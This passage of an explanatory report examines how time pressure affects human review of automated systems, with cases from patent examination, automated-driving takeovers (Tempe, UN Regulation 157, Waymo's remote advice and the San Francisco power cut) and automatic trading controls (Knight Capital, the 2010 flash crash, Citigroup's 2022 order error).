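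As patent examiners moved from GS-7 to GS-14, they granted between 9 and 19 percentage points more of their applications, depending on how the analysis allowed for experience and other factors. The office granted 68% of applications overall. Examiners also seem to have searched less. The share of earlier documents cited in granted patents that came from the examiner rather than the applicant fell by 4 percentage points. The share of rejections based on obviousness fell by a similar amount. These rejections take especially long to prepare because the examiner often has to piece together several earlier documents to show that the invention adds nothing significant.

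It is hard to separate time from everything else in most workplaces. Busy reviewers may have different cases from those with time to spare, or different abilities, and a countdown in a laboratory adds stress as well as taking time away. The patent office comes closer to changing only the hours, for several reasons:

- Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner with the same person at an earlier grade, so the result cannot arise just because lenient people get promoted.
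- Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so senior examiners do not get the easy ones.
- Examiners reach each grade after different numbers of years, which helps to separate promotion from experience. Grant rates jumped at promotion and eventually drifted down while an examiner stayed at the same grade.
- Examiners also get pay rises within a grade, with no cut in hours, and those rises did not bring a similar jump in grants.

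The main weakness is that supervision also changes. At the last two promotions, examiners gain the right to sign off some or all of their decisions alone, so they might grant more because they take less care. But grants also rose at earlier promotions, where the formal supervision rules stayed the same. Frakes and Wasserman add that examiners who were slacking would have no particular reason to cut back most on the slowest kind of rejection. The data still cannot rule out that supervisors informally relax their checks as they come to trust an examiner.

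It is also harder to show that the extra patents were mistakes than that examiners granted them. Owners were about 22 percentage points less likely to renew patents after four years when an examiner granted them at GS-14 than when the same examiner granted them at GS-7. But an owner may drop a valid patent because the product failed, and later patents cited the two groups at similar rates. Stronger evidence came later from challenges in the US and decisions by foreign patent offices on the same inventions, which suggest that the extra patents contain more errors, according to a review on Jotwell, a site that covers legal scholarship. The review also gives an estimate that more thorough examination would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million in legal and application costs alone. If that is right, giving examiners more time would be well worth the expense, and the patent office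 is wrong to economize on it.

The examiners mostly erred by granting applications they should have refused. The law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who runs out of time before setting out a reason to refuse it has to grant it. Many systems for approving AI output have the same bias, because approval takes one click while refusal needs an explanation. Hurry would probably push reviewers using those systems towards approval even if they had no special trust in the machine.

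### When hurry helps and extra time doesn't

Some experiments have found that people do better with a machine's advice when they are rushed. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes one by Rice and Keller (2009), in which people worked with a highly reliable automated aid. Those with enough time tended to ignore its recommendations and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Those under time pressure tended to follow the recommendations and did as well as the aid or better.

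In the drift-diffusion model, a little extra time to check a machine's advice can be worse than none, while a lot of extra time is better than either. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time, but people give its advice a head start of only 0.5 towards the threshold, the amount of evidence they need before deciding. If hurry has lowered the threshold to 0.5 as well, a person accepts the advice at once and is wrong 5% of the time, just like the aid. With slightly more time and a threshold of 1, the person sometimes overrules good advice on thin evidence, and the error rate rises to 12%. With a threshold of 3, it falls to 3%. This is a good argument for letting a very reliable system act alone when a person could only glance at its decisions, provided that somebody has measured its reliability on similar cases.

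The effect of time pressure also depends on whether people see a machine's advice before or after they inspect the evidence themselves. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to search X-rays of luggage. In the experiment where the aid's advice came before people inspected the image, the shorter limit worsened their performance whether or not they had the aid. In the experiment where the advice came afterwards, the shorter limit worsened performance only for people working without the aid. In both experiments, people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

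This partly conflicts with the alien experiment, where advice at the start did protect people's accuracy from the timer. Some of the difference may be because Swaroop and colleagues gave a short reason with each recommendation, which participants could check against the rules. They also describe work by Cao and colleagues, who always showed the AI's recommendation after people had given their own answer. Cutting the time to reconsider usually made people rely on the AI less, which makes sense if people stay close to whichever answer came first, in this case their own.

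Giving people more time does not reliably undo the effects of hurry. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. The timer did not significantly increase reliance on flawed advice when the recommendation came first. One likely reason is that people who had worked with the timer kept working quickly without it. A team's habits may likewise persist for some time after a manager relaxes a deadline, although this experiment lasted only 20 minutes, too short to show how long.

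In a study by Rastogi and colleagues, participants saw some predictions with planted errors and 28 exactly as the AI had made them. Of those 28, 7 were wrong. People disagreed with only about 10% of the 28, whether they had 10 seconds or 25. Even if every disagreement had fallen on a wrong prediction, they would have accepted most of the AI's natural mistakes. The extra time helped with errors they knew how to recognise, but they apparently couldn't recognise these.

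The same team then gave people 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high. When people could also see the AI's confidence, this split helped them reject wrong predictions made with low confidence. But overall accuracy was roughly the same as with the other ways of dividing the time.

### Separating lack of time from lack of skill or information

A reviewer who misses an error may have had too little time, too little skill or too little information. The remedies differ, and buying more time is often the most expensive. An operator can tell them apart by planting known errors in the work and changing one thing at a time:

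| What the operator changes | If reviewers then catch more errors, they had lacked |
|---|---|
| More time, with the same reviewers and material | Time |
| Source documents or a clearer display, with the same time limit | Information, or time to look for it |
| Training or more expert reviewers, with the same time limit | Skill, or the speed that comes with it |
| An independent answer before the advice appears, with the same total time | Independence from the advice |

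The second and third rows are ambiguous because information and skill both save time. Suppose an AI system summarises contracts, and the operator adds a link from each claim to the clause it summarises. If reviewers with one minute catch more errors but reviewers with an hour catch no more than before, the links only saved search time. If both groups improve, the links supplied something reviewers would not have found in an hour without them. So the operator needs to test each change under both a short and a long time limit.

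Before attributing missed errors to time pressure, the operator should also check whether people can catch them at all, by giving a few reviewers the planted errors with no AI recommendation and as much time as they want. An error that nobody catches under those conditions can't be used to measure the effect of hurry. Rastogi and colleagues did something close to this by planting errors that they expected trained participants to spot, and Rosbach and colleagues did it by collecting each pathologist's own estimate first.

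People who judge well on their own can judge badly with machine advice. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses assessed ten past intensive-care cases. With the most misleading AI predictions, they were 96 to 120% worse at telling emergencies from other cases than they were without AI. Some of these were cases that nurses handled easily alone. Adding notes that highlighted the relevant patient data made no significant difference. The researchers doubt that lack of effort was to blame, and think the predictions changed how the nurses thought about the patients. They did not vary the time allowed, so it is unclear whether a longer look would have helped.

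An operator comparing two time limits needs about 100 planted errors at each limit to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement as large as the one Rastogi and colleagues found, from 48% of errors caught to 67%. The test needs more errors if a few reviewers handle them all. A team that plants five errors a week would take most of a year to finish, but it could get an answer sooner by running the test on old cases, where a missed error does no harm.

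## Human takeover at short notice in automated driving

A person who takes over from an automated car may have only a few seconds to understand a road they were not watching. Researchers have timed these takeovers in well over a hundred experiments, which makes driving a good test of whether people can step in at short notice when an automated system fails.

SAE International, a standards body, sorts automated cars into levels. Three of them matter here:

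| Level | Who watches the road | If the software cannot cope |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (partial automation) | The driver, all the time | The driver has to notice and step in, possibly without a warning |
| 3 (conditional automation) | The software | The car asks the driver to take over |
| 4 (high automation) | The software | The car reaches a safe state by itself if nobody takes over |

Level 2 is a form of live supervision. At level 3 the driver may read or watch a film but must be ready to drive when the car signals, so the driver is often paying attention to something else when the takeover starts.

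### From the request to stable control

Suppose a level 3 car is doing 30 metres a second (67 mph) on a motorway while its driver reads a message on a phone. The lane markings disappear at some roadworks ahead, and the car sounds an alarm. The driver then has to:

1. notice the alarm and realise what it means
2. look up at the road
3. put the phone down and get both hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals
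4. work out where the other vehicles are, what the problem is and whether to brake, steer or carry on
5. act, and then hold the car steady at a suitable speed.

Some of these steps overlap, but the car travels 30 metres every second until the driver has finished them, or 300 metres if the whole process takes 10 seconds.

Most published takeover times end partway through step 5. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers generally detect this input when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10%. A driver who brakes hard without checking the mirror can therefore have a short takeover time.

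Getting physically ready to take over is easier for drivers than understanding the situation. Liang and colleagues cite experiments in which the time drivers took to get physically ready barely changed from one situation to another, perhaps because the movement is mostly reflex. A blog post by the software company TinyFish describes a simulator study of 79 people in which those distracted by reading or a video took hold of the wheel just as quickly as those who had watched the road, but then strayed 8 to 9 centimetres farther from the centre of the lane.

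### How long takeovers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, during which a car moving at 30 metres a second travels about 82 metres. Averages under particular conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, but much of that spread reflects what the experimenters asked people to do. In one study, people had to brake when they saw a bright red stop sign, and took 0.87 seconds. In the slowest study, they had a 60-second countdown and no reason to rush.

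Small differences in the situation had large effects on takeover time. Holding a phone or another device added an average of 1.33 seconds, during which a car at motorway speed travels 40 metres. Drivers were a second faster the second time they took over in the same experiment. They responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone, although only a few studies compared these signals.

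Averages also hide the slowest drivers, as they do for crews in nuclear control rooms. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton studied non-urgent takeovers. Their 26 drivers, at a simulated 70 mph, took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control, according to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. The slowest would have travelled about 800 metres in that time. Although that driver might have been much quicker in an emergency, the range shows that designing for the average driver will give some people too little time. Eriksson and Stanton recommend designing for the range.

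Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators. Only 5 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car. Liang and colleagues calculate that 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers took an average of 1.14 seconds, and warn that simulator times may not carry over to the road.

Drivers who have little time to take over respond sooner but tend to overreact, so quick takeovers are often poor. This is another case of the speed–accuracy trade-off. The time that researchers test most often for a distracted driver is 7 seconds, and some of those who tested it doubted that it was enough. More time helps up to a point, but Liang and colleagues found that takeovers get worse again when the warning comes far too early, partly because drivers may treat it as a false alarm.

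Liang and colleagues also looked at ten experiments that recommended a time budget. On average, drivers took 2.65 seconds to respond, and the recommended budget left them another 6 seconds. Those 6 seconds are a safety margin that researchers recommended. TinyFish describes them as the time a person needs before the results become acceptable, but nobody measured how long the driving stayed poor. Eight of the ten experiments recommended at least the longest budget they had tried, so the margin depends heavily on which budgets they tested. One experiment went up to 15 seconds, and without it the average margin falls to 5.3 seconds.

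A more direct test compared margins of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, and 4 seconds was the shortest that kept the collision rate within the researchers' limit. If an average driver takes 2.65 seconds to respond and needs another 4 to 6 to deal with the problem, the car should issue a takeover request 200 to 260 metres before the roadworks, and earlier for slow drivers.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

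Better software makes takeovers rarer, but it also leaves drivers less ready for them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial control rooms in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate the work they understand well and leave people the rest, which tends to be rare and difficult. The machine also does the routine work that used to keep those people in practice.

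Drivers also lose track of what is going on. A driver who has just looked up has to find out about the lorry in the next lane and the wet patch near the bridge, which they would already know about if they had been driving by hand for the last ten minutes. Asking drivers to keep watching doesn't help much, because people are bad at paying attention when almost nothing happens.

Drivers in the takeover experiments were one second faster on their second attempt, which gives this argument some support. But it usually came soon after the first. An owner who has to take over only twice a year gets no such practice, and few experiments last long enough to measure how well that owner would respond.

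Bainbridge's argument undermines a safety case that counts on the person to perform well when the software fails. It does not show that automation makes driving more dangerous overall. A car whose rare takeovers go badly could still crash less often than a human driver if it avoids enough ordinary mistakes.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car run by Uber killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo, with an employee in the driver's seat whose job was to watch the road and step in. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last few seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

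| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Travelling at about 44 mph | Looked down towards a mobile phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detected the pedestrian, and the software classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification changed repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and the software predicted that she would stay out of the car's path | Still looking down |
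| 1.5 | The software placed an unknown object partly in the lane and planned to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | The software recognised an emergency and held back the brakes for one second | Still looking down |
| 1.0 | Brakes still held back | Looked up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounded as the software planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Started to steer |

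The software had 5.6 seconds to respond but lost most of that time. Each time it changed the pedestrian's classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software was to check the hazard or the operator was to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash after that second, the software would not brake hard just to make the crash less severe. On a rough calculation, full braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed to under 20 mph, even allowing a quarter of a second for the brakes to take hold.

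The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo thought the two systems' radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own system working, varying the pedestrian's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so the real result might have been worse.

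The NTSB put the operator's failure to watch the road first among the causes, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator had spent 34% of the drive looking down towards the phone. The NTSB also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators weakly and doing too little about automation complacency. It described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of that complacency. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the operator was driving it for the second time that evening.

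Earlier in the drive, the car had warned that it was about to hand over control, and the same operator took the wheel 3 seconds later, close to the average in the experiments. The operator could respond to a clear request, but Uber's design relied on someone noticing a danger without being alerted.

### How UN Regulation 157 handles time

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for cars that keep themselves in lane on motorway-type roads, at up to 130 km/h, while the driver does something else. It gives the driver time to take over but does not rely on them to do so.

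When the car reaches a situation it cannot handle for long, it issues a "transition demand", a request for the driver to take over. It must keep driving in the meantime and make the request more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still has not responded, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it slows down, turns on its hazard lights and stops. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before beginning this manoeuvre, unless the car or its software has a severe fault.

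At 30 metres a second, the car travels 300 metres in those 10 seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the regulation's target limit, takes another 7.5 seconds and about 110 metres. For an event the car knows about in advance, such as the motorway exit, the regulation requires the car to make the request early enough to stop before it gets there. That means at least 410 metres ahead at this speed, and about 520 metres at 130 km/h.

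Ten seconds is longer than the roughly 8.7 seconds recommended on average across the ten experiments. The slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers would have needed more time, but under this rule the car stops if the driver takes too long, which is usually much better than a crash.

The regulation also requires the car to brake or swerve by itself when a collision is imminent, with full braking if necessary, instead of leaving the emergency to the driver. Uber's design in Tempe held back the brakes and relied on the operator.

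The car also has to check that somebody is there to respond. It treats the driver as available only if at least two kinds of evidence, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, have confirmed it in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning goes on for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. If a driver falls asleep, nearly a minute could pass before the car begins to stop, so the rule is safe only if the software can drive competently without help for that long.

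Stopping can also be dangerous. The regulation requires the car to stop in the least risky place it can reach, but some cars cannot change lanes by themselves. These cars stop in their current lane, which on a motorway may leave them in the path of a lorry.

### Remote advice for driverless cars

A driverless taxi has no driver who can take over. Waymo, which runs the best-known service, has its cars handle urgent situations themselves and request advice from remote staff when a situation is unclear. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these staff do not drive the car or watch it continuously, and the car can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

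This works because the car can usually slow down or stop while it waits. Staff who cannot help with a one-second emergency can still help a stationary car get around a badly parked van. Only a specialised team in the United States can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

Driving a car remotely would leave much less room for delay than advising it remotely. Waymo gives a typical delay of 150 milliseconds each way for staff in the United States and 250 for those abroad. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, a car travelling at 30 metres a second moves 15 metres between sending a picture and receiving a reply, not counting the time the person takes to think. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report on seven companies by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that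 a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It found no research or federal standard on how much delay is safe for remote advice. Some companies told Markey's office that their cars are often designed to pull over if they cannot reach staff in time.

An automated car that has time to request human help can still get a wrong answer. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were on. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were out, according to the NTSB. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. Markey's office asked whether a slow connection caused the error, but the worker was in Michigan, so distance probably doesn't explain it. The car was already stationary and could have waited for a second opinion.

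### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo programs its cars to treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes ask staff for confirmation first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day and sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road for an answer and added to the congestion.

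The staff ran out of review capacity because so many requests had the same cause. One worker for every 43 cars may be enough if the cars need help at different times, but in a power cut many need it at once. A power cut can also break the cars' connection to the workers, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that this outage also knocked out mobile networks.

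People trying to clear the streets also had trouble reaching Waymo. City dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for emergency services, an official said in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

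Stopping under uncertainty was sensible for each car individually, but many stopped cars together can do a lot of harm even if one alone does little. Some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, according to an analysis by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

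Waymo paused the service in the area and has since begun giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they request confirmation less often. This should shorten the queue without more staff, but it also removes a check, so it is an improvement only if the cars handle unlit junctions well without help. Waymo had introduced the check when its fleet was smaller, and the check had worked during smaller power cuts. Even a staged release would have missed the problem unless one of the stages included a very large power cut.

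Complaints have continued since the changes. KQED reports that after another traffic breakdown on 4 July 2026, the city's mayor wrote a letter about Waymo and a city supervisor asked the company to explain the breakdown.

### When it is safer not to rely on a driver

There is a good case for letting the car make the most urgent decisions. People take nearly 3 seconds on average to begin a takeover and longer to do it well. They also get worse at it without practice, and they stop watching the road. Automatic brakes do not have these problems. The Tempe crash and the UN rules both suggest that a car should handle the first few seconds itself and leave people the decisions that can wait.

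The public figures for 2026 do not show how much safer this makes the roads. Waymo's cars were driving more than four million miles a week in February, and the company says it has improved road safety over more than 100 million driverless miles. Its accounts of the power cut and of remote assistance give no crash rates to support this. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often remote staff step in, so it is hard to judge how much the cars still depend on them. A fair comparison would need injuries per mile for driverless cars and human drivers on the same streets, and would have to include harm from blocked ambulances and fire engines.

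Even with good software, a car can be safe without a human driver only if it can recognise trouble, reach a safe state unaided and wait there without endangering anyone. A robotaxi run by Cruise, then part of General Motors, failed to meet the last condition in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. The robotaxi then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it. Pulling over is usually right after a minor collision, but the software had not recognised that she was trapped, and staying put would have been far safer.

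In Santa Monica, California, in 2026, a Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph when it braked and hit a student who was on foot, according to the NTSB. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately, and the student walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote worker called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road. No remote worker could have braked in time, but once the car had stopped, a person had time to decide when it should move again.

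## Automatic limits and pauses in electronic trading

Trading firms' computers send orders to stock exchanges in milliseconds or microseconds, so people cannot check each order first. Firms and regulators have therefore moved most of the checking into software. Several expensive accidents show which automatic checks work and what happens when a firm relies on people instead.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates US stock markets. Its rule *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) describes trading programs that could place more than 1,000 orders a second. If a person needed five seconds to approve each order, one program would need 5,000 people, and its orders would arrive after prices had moved. Supervising trades live is also too slow. In the SEC's example, a faulty program keeps repeating an order for 300 shares at $20. If staff take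 two minutes to notice, it will have placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

Software can check an order in far less time than a person. The main kinds of automatic limit are:

- price and size limits, which reject an order that is far from the market price or unusually large
- capital thresholds, which block new orders once a firm has put a set amount of money at risk
- kill switches, which disconnect a program or a whole firm from the market
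- trading halts, which stop everyone from trading a share, or the whole market, for a while.

SEC Rule 15c3-5 applies to brokers that connect directly to an exchange. Before orders reach the market, the brokers' systems must block any that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, or that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they repeat earlier orders. With limited exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself. Before the rule, some brokers let customers trade under the broker's name with no checks.

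People still have a role under the rule. The broker chooses the thresholds and must review its controls at least once a year, its chief executive must certify them, and surveillance staff must get immediate reports of completed trades. But the rule is clearer about timing than Article 14 of the EU AI Act, because a control that acts only after the order has gone in does not comply.

The speed of trading is largely a choice, but no single firm can slow the market down, so each firm has to design its checks for the market's existing speed.

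### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a faulty software update. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error back several years.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to different exchanges. It still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, without retesting the function. In late July 2012, Knight installed new software that reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician forgot to update one of the eight servers, and Knight did not have a second person check the work.

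From 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that named the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". The market did not open until 9:30, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it did any harm. But Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts and staff generally did not read them, so nobody knew there was a fault to find.

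When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth did not register when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept sending more orders. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. Its loss averaged about $10 million a minute. Other investors also got distorted prices. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume, and the price moved by more than 10%.

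Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened, but their monitoring screen was not connected to the system sending the orders, so it could not stop a trade. The screen gave no automatic alerts and did not show the limits, so staff had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy.

The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. If Knight's $6.65 billion of positions built up at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about a second. Knight knew how to build automatic shutdowns, because one of its trading groups already used them for some strategies.

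Staff then made things worse with a hurried repair, removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked while the router was still trading. They understandably suspected the software because it was only a few days old, but removing it caused those servers to run Power Peg too. Staff could have disconnected the router before looking for the cause, but Knight had no procedure for when to do that, and the SEC concluded that it needed one.

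A simpler automatic check could have caught the error without anyone understanding its cause. The SEC suggested comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it, which would have shown that 212 incoming orders had produced millions of outgoing ones.

Rule 15c3-5 already required better controls than Knight had. Knight's compliance staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the router failed. The firm had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk used test data in the live market, but it had fixed little beyond that particular problem. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the first case under the rule.

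### The flash crash and the five-second pause

Knight's losses came from its own faulty program, but on 6 May 2010, programs at many firms reacted to one another, and US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes the findings of the SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

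Investors were already nervous about European government debt that afternoon. At 2:32, a fund manager began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The manager had once taken five hours to complete a sale at least that large, doing some of it by hand. This time a program did all the selling in about 20 minutes.

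The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. A busy market can usually absorb more selling, but volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. If they pass 1,000 contracts around ten times, the volume is 10,000 and the program sells another 900, even if nobody has appeared who wants to keep any.

High-speed traders began buying and quickly reselling contracts on a large scale. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the total volume, but together ended up holding only about 200 more than before. Prices fell 1.7% in roughly the same period. Buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had fallen to $58 million, from $6 billion that morning.

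At 2:45:28, the exchange's software stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose, although the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51.

Five seconds is too short to investigate a crash. CME Group, which runs the exchange, says the pause worked because traders could enter, change or cancel orders, and this brought buyers back. The pause therefore gained time without anyone having to diagnose the problem. The regulators also concluded that a pause can help, but we cannot tell from one crash whether prices would have recovered without the pause. CME Group has an interest in defending its market, and it disputes how much blame the fund manager deserves, saying the manager accounted for less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the crash.

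The pause did not cover individual shares, some of which fell much further. Many trading firms' own automatic pauses went off at about the same time. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were wrong or reflected a disaster they had not yet heard about. Some firms stayed out of the market, while others traded by hand, which limited them to a few shares. With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny.

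Like San Francisco's robotaxis in the power cut, each firm had a good reason to stop, but the market needed some of them to keep buying. Pausing only part of a market can also backfire. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on, and Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash* reports the regulators' hypothesis that this made the fall worse.

After the market closed, exchanges and the industry's own regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60% away from their 2:40 levels. They did not cancel the trades of investors who had sold at a 50% discount.

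### Circuit breakers and price bands

A circuit breaker automatically halts trading after a large price move. The US already had market-wide breakers in 2010, but that year's flash crash did not trigger them. Regulators and exchanges responded by adding breakers for individual shares, which at first stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

Since 2013, US exchanges have used price bands instead. Nobody can trade a share above or below set limits around its average price over the previous five minutes. The limits are 5% from that average for most large companies during most of the day, and wider for many smaller ones. If the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. A band can block a sale at a penny while letting sales at sensible prices continue, so it disrupts ordinary trading less than a halt does.

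The market-wide breakers now depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it is late in the day. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% breaker went off four times in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

These limits respond to price moves whatever the cause, which makes them fast but means they miss errors that do not move prices much. Knight traded 154 stocks by mistake, and the SEC linked its trades to price moves of more than 5% in only 75 of them. Knight needed a limit on its own positions as well as limits on market prices.

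Halts can also encourage the selling they are meant to calm. Suppose the market is down 6% and trading will halt if it falls 7%. Someone who has to sell today may rush to do so before the halt, which pushes prices closer to the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect.

The best-known warning about automatic pauses comes from China, where a new rule in January 2016 stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, when it reached the second within minutes of reopening. The authorities suspended the rule after four trading days. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, so the episode does not show how much of the fall the rule caused. But because the thresholds were so close together, people had a strong reason to hurry once trading resumed. The first two US thresholds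 are further apart, at 7% and 13%, and none of the four falls that triggered the first in March 2020 went on to reach the second.

### Citigroup's warnings and hard blocks

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority investigated, and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives an almost minute-by-minute account of the morning.

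The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700. A data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed a total of −58,000,000, which looked right when the trader checked it. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

At 8:56, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest were soft blocks, which a trader can dismiss. Reading all 711 at one per second would have taken nearly 12 minutes, but dismissing the soft ones took one click. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final box showing the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion.

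The table shows what happened to the $444 billion:

| Check | Amount stopped |
|---|---|
| Soft blocks that the trader could dismiss | None |
| Hard blocks on individual stocks | $248 billion |
| Checks on entry to the trading program | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion |
| The trader's own cancellation at 9:10 | $24.6 billion |
| Nothing stopped it | $1.4 billion |

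Soft blocks are a form of prior approval, and here the person approving the order was the one who had made the mistake. They can be useful when large orders are sometimes legitimate, because a hard block would stop those too. But a firm can set a hard limit well above any order it would plausibly want to place. Citigroup's New York desk had blocked baskets of shares above a set total value since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The London desk had no such limit, and the FCA found that having one would have prevented the whole incident.

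London's hard blocks applied a $2 billion maximum to each stock separately, which let through 291 orders worth $196 billion in total. Knight's router likewise did its damage through a huge number of small orders. Systems that limit each action therefore also need a limit on the combined total.

Limits also go out of date. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a stock after its price moved 15%. The firm had raised this threshold from 5% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and did not review it again until after the error. At 5%, the control would have stopped more of the sales.

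Live supervision mostly failed. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. When European markets fell, the covering team rang other trading desks and read the news to find out why. A third team's software filtered out most of the alerts, and it e-mailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

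The trader noticed the problem at 9:07 on a screen that showed the desk's overall risk, and cancelled the order three and a half minutes later. Part of the order was still unsold because the program was spreading the sale over the day. If it had tried to sell everything at once, much less would have been left to cancel. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of about £62 million.

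### Central banks and AI traders

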